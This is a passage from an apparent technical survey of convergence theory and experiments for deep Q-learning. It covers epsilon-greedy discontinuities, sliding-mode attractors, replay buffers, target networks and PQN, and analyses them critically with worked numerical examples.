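where b, S and C are now averages over the data that this region's epsilon-greedy policy generates. On a boundary, the inclusion allows every weighted average of the neighbouring regions' directions.

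In the cycling example, the direction at zero is −1.85 on the right and 0.85 on the left. Both point towards zero, and they cancel if the weight spends 31% of its time on the right, the same share as in the buffer of all past data. Gopalan and Thoppe call such a point a sliding-mode attractor. In the trap example, the directions at zero are 1.85 on the right and −0.85 on the left. They can also cancel, but both point away from zero, so any small disturbance sends the weight to one of the two stable fits.

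### The limits of linear Q-learning and SARSA

Gopalan and Thoppe prove that the differential inclusion describes all bounded long-run behaviour of linear Q-learning and SARSA with epsilon-greedy exploration. SARSA's target uses the value of a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, instead of the maximum value used in Q-learning. Richard Sutton listed SARSA's behaviour as an open problem in 1999, after experiments in which the weights neither diverged nor settled but seemed to chatter near a good policy.

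The theorem assumes that the features are linearly independent, that every epsilon-greedy policy has a unique long-run state distribution, and that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Under these assumptions, if the weights stay bounded, they converge with probability one to a connected set. A solution of the inclusion can remain in this set forever, and one can get from any point of the set to any other by following solutions and making arbitrarily small jumps. Both a single equilibrium and a closed loop have these properties. The theorem does not rule out divergence, and it does not give a convergence rate or the probability of reaching a particular limit.

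The original version of the theorem drew each state from the long-run distribution of the current policy. A later version added an idealised replay buffer of finite length and a target network, and the work appeared in a journal as *Does DQN Learn?* (2026). The possible limits do not depend on the buffer length, the refresh rate of the target network or the exact step sizes. This is plausible when the steps shrink to zero, because the weights then barely change over the length of a buffer and, in the proof, the target network catches up with them. This independence does not carry over to complete regressions, since the buffer length determines how far θ swings in the cycling example. Even with shrinking steps, these settings can influence which of the possible limits a run reaches.

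The same method gives a new proof that tabular Q-learning converges. Its update direction also changes abruptly, but every allowed direction reduces the largest error. In continuous time, the error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−p_min(1−γ)t), where p_min is the smallest long-run probability of any state-action pair under any of the epsilon-greedy policies. Q-learning with linear function approximation has no such general guarantee.

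### Three runs from the same starting weights

Gopalan and Thoppe also ran a DQN-style algorithm with a linear Q-function on a task with two states, two actions and γ = 0.9. They used Q∗ as one of the two features, so the weights (1, 0) represent it exactly. The agent explored with ε = 0.05 and had a buffer of 10 transitions, minibatches of 8 and a target network refreshed every 8 steps. They started three runs from the same weights, for which the greedy policy was already optimal. One run converged to Q∗, one settled on a worse policy, and one ended up oscillating between two worse policies.

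The paper's transition probabilities, rewards and features determine how good each policy is and where the average update leads while that policy is greedy.

| Greedy actions in states 1 and 2 | True values of states 1 and 2 | Updates lead towards | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 (optimal) | 2.58 and 1.91 | (1, 0), in the same region | Stable |
| 2 and 2 | 0.39 and −0.55 | (0.23, −0.59), in the same region | Stable |
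| 1 and 1 | −1.34 and −1.52 | (−0.61, −0.14), in the region of "1 and 2" | Oscillation |
| 1 and 2 | −2.38 and −2.76 | (−1.18, 0.69), in the region of "1 and 1" | Oscillation |

The last two policies push the weights into each other's regions, as in the cycling example, so the weights approach a point on the shared boundary, at about (−1.07, 0.20). The two directions cancel there only if the worst policy is greedy about 89% of the time. The oscillating run started with the best of the four deterministic policies but ended up alternating between the two worst.

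Large early steps probably contributed to the spread of results. The step size at update n was 2/n, so it started at 2. With a fixed target, a step of that size on a single transition would reverse the sign of that transition's error and make it 4 to 13 times as large, depending on the state-action pair. This could easily move the weights into another region. Smaller early steps might have kept more runs near the optimum, but the other two attractors would still exist.

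The task is realizable but not complete, because applying T∗ to the zero function gives the four immediate rewards, which no combination of the two features can reproduce. Unlimited data would not remove the bad attractors, since the inclusion already describes average updates without sampling noise.

In another two-state task, where the features cannot represent Q∗, every deterministic policy has a region, but the updates always lead to the worst policy. The learned policy has values of −4.36 and −1.86 in the two states, compared with −0.34 and 0.72 for the best policy. Young and Sutton (2020) had already demonstrated oscillation, multiple fixed points and consistent convergence to the worst policy in experiments with several value-based methods. They also gave examples in which the number of solutions changes with a reward or a transition probability.

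Greedy actions also change quickly in deep networks. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that a few updates of DQN on Atari change the greedy action in a large fraction of states. The assumption that the policy stays nearly constant between updates can therefore fail badly in practice. Rapid changes during training do not prove that a network has a sliding-mode attractor, however, because its values may still be improving.

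### How epsilon creates and removes solutions

Lim and Lee vary ε in two problems with a single state. In one, γ is 0.99, the actions give rewards of 0.5 and 0.48, and both the behaviour and the target use the epsilon-greedy policy. Depending on ε, the equation for the weight has no solution, one solution or several. Their row condition for convergence holds throughout and would guarantee a solution if the policy were continuous, so the jump in the policy makes the solution disappear.

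In the other problem, the target uses the greedy policy and the rewards are −0.1 and −0.78. For ε below about 0.1, the only solution has the wrong greedy action, and Q-learning converges to it. For larger ε, another solution appears with the optimal greedy action, but Q-learning cannot converge to it because the average update moves nearby weights away from it.

The one-weight function from the earlier examples shows how this can happen. Let the agent stay in the same state forever, with γ = 0.99, and let action 1 pay −0.78 and action 2 pay −0.1. The estimates are again θ and 2θ. At ε = 0.1, the stable solution is θ = −6.8, which makes the worse action greedy. When θ is positive, the average update is

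−0.229 + 0.011θ

which is zero at θ = 20.8. The greedy action there is correct, but its estimated value is 41.6, while its true value is −10. If θ is slightly above 20.8, the updates increase it without limit. If it is slightly below, they lower it until it reaches the bad solution.

The solution with the optimal policy exists only for ε above 0.078. Exploration adds samples of action 1, whose target contains the value of action 2 in the next step. Each unit increase in θ raises this target by 1.98 but raises the prediction for action 1 by only 1. With enough such samples, the average update moves θ away from the solution. A researcher who checked only whether the solution exists would miss this and conclude that more exploration had helped.

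Lim and Lee also cite work by Lu and colleagues (2018) in which the features cannot represent the optimal policy. For some values of ε, Q-learning then finds a worse policy than the best one the features can represent.

### Smoothed policies

The jump disappears if the action probabilities depend continuously on the estimates. Meyn (2024) develops this approach in *Stability of Q-learning through design and optimism* and *The projected Bellman equation in reinforcement learning*. The behaviour policy, which Meyn calls a tamed Gibbs policy, mixes uniformly random actions with Boltzmann exploration. For large weights, the Boltzmann part becomes less sensitive to differences between estimates, so doubling all the weights does not change the action probabilities.

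According to Lim and Lee, work by Meyn and by Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) shows that linear Q-learning with such a policy has a solution and keeps its weights bounded. Liu, Xie and Zhang also give a rate at which the weights approach a bounded set. These results hold without a target network or a projection to keep the weights small. However, they require particular choices in designing the policy, and a bounded set can contain more than one solution.

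The cycling example shows what smoothing can achieve. Suppose the agent takes action 2 with probability

p = 0.05 + 0.9/(1 + e^(−10θ))

instead of switching from 0.05 to 0.95 at θ = 0. A solution now exists at θ = −0.058, and small gradient steps converge to it. The better action is greedy there, but the estimates are only −0.058 and −0.115, so the agent still takes the worse action 37% of the time. Its average reward is about 0.25, less than the 1/3 it earns in the long run with the buffer of all past data. A sharper policy brings the average closer to 1/3, because the probability of action 2 approaches the same one-third share.

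Complete regressions on fresh data still oscillate with this smoothed policy. Near the solution, changing θ by 0.01 moves the next fit by about 0.028 in the opposite direction, so the error grows from round to round. Smoothing doesn't remove the trap either, since the trap example still has a good fit near 0.48 and a bad one near −0.74 under the same policy.

### Why the convergence and regret theorems still hold

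None of these examples meets all the assumptions of the earlier theorems. Completeness matters most because without it, the regression has to accept larger errors at some state-action pairs to reduce errors at others, and the current policy determines how much weight each pair gets. When completeness holds, a jump in the data distribution has no effect on a regression with unlimited data, as long as the data cover every pair.

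The one-state problems violate completeness by a wide margin, because the largest error is at least 1 in both of them for every value of θ. When values are off by 1, the greedy action can earn up to 2 less than the best action, which is the entire difference between the two rewards. Error bounds that allow for imperfect approximation therefore don't rule out the bad fit.

The regret bound of Liu and colleagues also requires the network to approximate the Bellman targets more and more closely as the number of episodes grows. An agent with a single weight cannot meet this requirement. At the bad fit in the trap example, it loses 1.9 per episode relative to the best policy, so its regret grows linearly even though the myopia constant is 1, the easiest case for exploration. Lowering ε towards zero would not help, because the agent would choose the wrong action more often.

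Fan and colleagues, Cai and colleagues, and Xu and Gu avoid the jump in their proofs by fixing the data distribution. Zhang and colleagues allow epsilon-greedy data, but they assume realizability and a start close to the solution. The one-state problems are not realizable, but the task with the three runs is. Near that task's solution, the updates behave much as a local convergence theorem would predict. Within about 0.19 of (1, 0), the greedy actions do not change, and sufficiently small average updates always bring the weights closer to the solution.

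Starting with the optimal greedy policy is a much weaker condition than starting near the solution in weight space. Multiplying all the weights of a linear Q-function by a positive number leaves the greedy actions unchanged, so the weights (0.01, 0) and (100, 0) both give the optimal policy in that task. The local theorem depends only on the distance to the solution in weight space, and an agent cannot infer this distance from the high reward its current policy earns.

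## Experiments that test the assumptions

Nobody knows Q∗ for an Atari game, so Atari experiments cannot measure the error that the theorems bound and have to use a substitute such as the score. Small tasks allow more direct tests, but they involve far less data and much smaller networks.

### Buffer size and exploration in Pong

Zhang and colleagues tested their convergence theorem, which predicts a final error proportional to 1/√N for a buffer of N transitions, on the Atari game Pong. They trained double DQN, a variant that reduces overestimation, for up to 200 episodes, or about 400,000 steps. ε fell geometrically from 1 to 0.01, and N ranged from 400 to 2,500. They defined the error as 21, a perfect score, minus the test score. The error, averaged over 10 runs per buffer size, was almost linear in 1/√N.

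This range is too narrow to establish the exponent, because 1/√N falls only by a factor of 2.5 from N = 400 to N = 2,500. An error that shrank like N^{−1/4} would also look nearly straight on such a plot, deviating from a line by at most about 6% of its total range.

The buffers were also tiny. Episodes averaged about 2,000 steps, so the smallest buffer held a fifth of an episode and the largest little more than one. The theorem assumes independent samples at every N, but in these experiments a larger buffer made the samples less correlated and more varied. The improvement may come from these effects and not from the reduction in statistical error that the theorem predicts.

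Another test compared three exploration schedules. The agent whose ε fell from 1 to 0.01 ended with the best scores. With ε fixed at 0.1, scores followed a similar course but rose more slowly. With ε fixed at 0, they rose fastest at first but ended lowest and were the least stable.

Zhang and colleagues write that the slow progress at ε = 0.1 matches their finding that a small ε slows convergence, but in their theorem a smaller ε speeds it up. The fast start at ε = 0 fits the theorem. The comparison between the decaying ε and the fixed ε of 0.1 is harder to interpret. A geometric decay from 1 to 0.01 passes 0.1 halfway, so the decaying agent explored more than the fixed one in the first half of the decay and less in the second.

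The poor final result at ε = 0 has been attributed to a smaller region of convergence. But with N = 2,000 and the theorem's constants set to 1, raising ε from 0 to 1 enlarges the region's radius by only about 2%. A simpler explanation is that an agent without exploration rarely tries the actions it undervalues.

Pong is also an easy test of exploration, because every rally ends in a point for one side. It can't show what happens when a task requires many exploratory actions in a row.

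### Epsilon schedules on CartPole

*DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (Perkins, Escobar and Green, 2025) compared more schedules for ε on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps. Among exponential schedules ε = β^t, β = 0.9999 gave the highest reward. Larger values kept the agent acting randomly for too long, and smaller ones left it stuck with a poor policy. An inverse schedule did best overall, at nearly 300 points, and linear and logarithmic schedules did worse.

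They suggest that decaying ε rapidly works better. Their logarithmic schedule is a counterexample, since it was down to 0.31 after 1,000 iterations, when 0.9999^t was still 0.90.

When the same study removed the replay buffer, rewards late in training were about half those with prioritised replay, which draws transitions with large errors more often. Prioritised replay scored about 100 points higher than uniform replay with three of the schedules, about 100 lower with β = 0.9999, and did very badly with the inverse schedule. Perkins and colleagues report that results differed substantially from run to run, so the 100-point differences may be noise.

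### How dependent the samples in a minibatch are

Halgryn and colleagues measured the dependence that their error bound allows for. They used CartPole, the small gridworld FrozenLake and Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft. Their mixing coefficient τ(k) needs a forecast based on the entire past, which nobody can compute from data, so they estimated a substitute in four steps.

1. For each state-action pair in a sequence, find the 20 most similar pairs.
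2. Look k places ahead of each of these 20 and compare the results with all pairs in the sequence, using the Wasserstein distance.
3. Take the largest distance over all starting points.
4. Shuffle the outcomes, repeat the calculation, and subtract the result to correct for chance differences.

Dependence fell quickly along the trajectories of trained agents in FrozenLake and Lunar Lander, and much more slowly in CartPole. In the training minibatches, it decayed roughly exponentially in all three tasks, but some remained at short distances. Halgryn and colleagues conclude that replay weakens dependence without removing it, and that their sampler can substantially change the pattern of dependence.

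The minibatches came from the paper's block sampler rather than DQN's uniform one. With blocks of 42 transitions and gaps of two, a minibatch of 128 covers a stretch of only 134 steps, and two entries k places apart in the minibatch are at most k + 6 steps apart in the trajectory. Such small gaps can hardly explain why dependence fell so much faster in the CartPole minibatches than along the trajectories. However, the trajectories came from a trained agent that balanced the pole for all 500 steps, whereas the minibatches came from an agent still learning. Its episodes were often shorter, so a stretch of 134 steps could include several unrelated episodes.

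The estimate is also biased downward at large k. In a minibatch of 128 entries, only 128 − k have a successor k places later, and 20 of these form the comparison group. As k grows, the group makes up more of the full set, which reduces the measured distance between them. The distance is multiplied by about 0.84 at k = 1, 0.74 at k = 50 and 0.29 at k = 100, and the estimate drops to zero at k = 107. This effect is too gradual to explain a steep initial decline, but it makes the tail of the curve unreliable.

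DQN's uniform sampling would give much weaker dependence. The buffer in the CartPole experiment held up to 100,000 transitions. If we sort 128 random draws from a full buffer by time, neighbours are about 780 steps apart on average, longer than the longest possible episode. The measurements therefore do not show that independence is a poor approximation for DQN's own minibatches. They also come from a single run per task, and Halgryn and colleagues did not test whether dependence made the regression less accurate.

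### Refresh intervals in a gridworld and Lunar Lander

Weissmann and colleagues tested their recommendation to let M grow on a 4 × 4 gridworld with 52 state-action pairs, where the rewards make it easy to overestimate a bad route. The average reward is −0.015 for leaving an ordinary cell and −0.05 for leaving a cell in a noisy region, where each reward is either −2.1 or 2.0. The agent therefore has to detect a mean difference of 0.035 in rewards with a standard deviation of about 2.

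Each update used a state-action pair drawn uniformly at random, as the theorem permits. The experiment compared constant and growing values of M over 50 random seeds. The table lists the results for constant M. Its third column gives the typical error of a plain average of the noisy rewards that one entry receives in a round.

| M | Updates per entry and round | Typical error of the average | Error of the Q-table, γ = 0.9 | Error of the Q-table, γ = 0.95 |
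|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19 | 0.47 | Levels off high | High throughout |
| 10,000 | 192 | 0.15 | Levels off high | Levels off high |
| 100,000 | 1,923 | 0.05 | Falls to about 0.1 | Falls to a low level |

This agrees with the theory that a constant M leaves an error that more rounds cannot remove, and that a higher discount factor makes this error worse. At γ = 0.9, growing schedules reached the lowest errors in the comparison. At γ = 0.95, a schedule that started at M = 1,000 could still leave a substantial error. The schedule increases M more slowly when γ is high. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 takes about 370,000 updates at γ = 0.7, but 2.8 million at γ = 0.95.

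The experiment does not separate the effect of M from that of the step size. Within a round, the step size shrinks to 0.094 after 1,000 updates and to 0.001 after 100,000, so a long round also averages over more rewards. Weissmann and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary Q-learning (M = 1) to its large constant step size. Tabular Q-learning converges even at M = 1 if the step size shrinks over the whole run, so this failure is not evidence that frequent refreshes are harmful in themselves.

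Another experiment tested the paper's proposal to refresh the target once the inner loop is accurate enough, or after one million updates at the latest. This converged better than always running all one million updates.

The Lunar Lander experiment trained a DQN with plain gradient descent instead of Adam to stay close to the theory. Short refresh intervals sometimes failed completely, medium ones learned quickly but stopped improving, and long ones learned slowly but succeeded. Letting the interval grow helped when it started short and did no harm when it started long. Only this test extends the recommendation to a neural network. The step size again shrank within each round, from 0.01 to 0.0001, so these runs do not isolate the effect of M either.

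### Controlled studies of whole agents, 2018 to 2020

Earlier experiments varied the parts of deep Q-learning without testing a particular theorem. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, trained many variants of DQN on Atari games to see how often they diverged. The estimated values often exceeded 100, the largest true value possible with γ = 0.99 and rewards clipped to at most 1, but they did not grow without limit. Separate target networks made these overestimates less common. The linear counterexamples show that divergence is possible, and this study suggests that large but bounded errors are the more common problem in Atari games.

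In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) used small problems in which they could calculate exact Bellman updates. This let them remove one source of error at a time by replacing an approximation with the exact calculation. Larger networks learned more stably, although they can overfit when samples are limited. Training on a broad distribution of state-action pairs also helped. The benefit of large networks fits the theory's emphasis on completeness, since a richer function class can represent more Bellman targets. Overfitting is a reason not to run every regression to convergence when data are scarce.

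In *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) varied the size of the replay buffer and the age of its data independently. A larger buffer substantially improved Rainbow, an agent that combines several extensions of DQN, but not DQN. They traced the difference to multi-step returns, which add up several observed rewards before using an estimated value. Fresher data also generally helped. The benefit of a large buffer therefore depends on how the agent computes its targets, a dependence that the error bounds do not capture.

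### Q-learning without a replay buffer or target network

*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows et al., 2024) removes both the replay buffer and the target network. Its algorithm, parallelised Q-network (PQN), runs many copies of the environment at once. The agent follows the current epsilon-greedy policy for a few steps in each copy, trains the network on this batch, and then discards the data. The network uses layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which rescales a layer's values to a mean of zero and a fixed variance for each input.

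PQN also uses λ-returns, which mix observed rewards with estimated values. The target for step t is

R_t = r_t + γ [ λR_{t+1} + (1 − λ) max_a Q(s_{t+1}, a) ]

The algorithm calculates these targets backwards from the last step of each short run. Setting λ = 0 gives the one-step target used in Q-learning.

On 10 Atari games, PQN scored higher than double DQN, with and without prioritised replay, after the same number of frames. It took 780,000 gradient steps, about one per 64 transitions, while the double DQN agents took 12.5 million, or one per four. With another 100 million frames, PQN reached Rainbow's median score over 57 games. Gallici and colleagues estimate that it trains about 50 times faster than Rainbow, which takes around three days per game. The Atari results come from three random seeds.

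PQN differs from DQN in many ways, so these comparisons do not show which change matters. Further tests changed one part at a time.

- Removing LayerNorm lowered Atari scores significantly.
- λ = 0.65 gave much better Atari scores than λ = 0.
- Adding a replay buffer of one million transitions left final performance unchanged, but training took about six times as long.
- More parallel environments improved learning, although PQN could also learn with few.

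Other researchers have since built on this design. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) proposes a new image-processing network for Atari agents and describes PQN as stable enough not to need a target network.

Work on other algorithms also supports the use of parallel environments. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) studied PPO, which trains a policy directly, and found that for the same amount of data, adding environments helped more than running each one for longer. PQN behaved differently in some respects, and the paper suggests that PQN's loss function is the reason. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) generally found that more environments gave better results for the same total number of steps. But using more environments also meant larger minibatches and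 fewer updates, so the gain may not come from weaker correlation alone.

### What PQN implies for theories of replay

PQN shows that deep Q-learning can work without a large replay buffer, so replay is not the only way to get sufficiently independent data. In the earlier correlation model with ρ = 0.99, taking 32 steps in each of 128 environments estimates a mean about as accurately as 142 independent samples. Taking the same 4,096 steps consecutively in one environment would estimate it only about as accurately as 21.

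Adding a buffer of a million transitions, which contains data from many past policies, did not improve PQN's final performance. This is a greater problem for the argument that learning needs such data. At least in that test, the current policy and its random actions covered enough state-action pairs. Old data may still help on tasks with harder exploration. PQN reached human-level scores in 40 of the 57 Atari games, and Gallici and colleagues report that it did worst mainly in games that are hard to explore, where the regret bounds for epsilon-greedy exploration are weakest.

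PQN also keeps its targets fixed for a short time, computing the λ-returns for a batch once and using them for every gradient step on that batch. With four minibatches and two passes over the data, for example, M would be 8. PQN therefore still has outer rounds and an inner loop. Fan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both assume that each round uses a fresh set of data, which fits PQN better than DQN.

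Gallici and colleagues offer a different explanation for its stability. They prove that when evaluating a fixed policy, a sufficiently wide network with LayerNorm and a penalty on large weights converges without a target network. LayerNorm limits the size of the network's features whatever distribution the data come from, and the penalty controls the remaining instability. On Baird's counterexample, the combination prevented divergence, and LayerNorm accounted for most of the effect.

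However, the penalty can severely distort values, as it can in linear Q-learning. In the earlier one-state example with a true value of 100, the penalty that this theorem requires would reduce the learned value to at most 3.9 if no activation function follows LayerNorm. Gallici and colleagues used the penalty only on Baird's counterexample, so their successful Atari agent lacks one of the two parts that the convergence proof needs.

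The error bounds for fitted Q-iteration also do not apply to PQN, because a λ-return includes rewards from later exploratory actions, so its mean is generally not T∗Q. In the original two-state example, the correct target for moving from A is 4. With λ = 0.65, runs of two steps and correct values for all states, the mean target is 3.9 at ε = 0.1 and 3.0 at ε = 1, the exploration rate at which PQN starts training. Even a perfect regression on these targets would not be a step of value iteration, yet PQN learned much better with them than with the one-step targets that the theory assumes.
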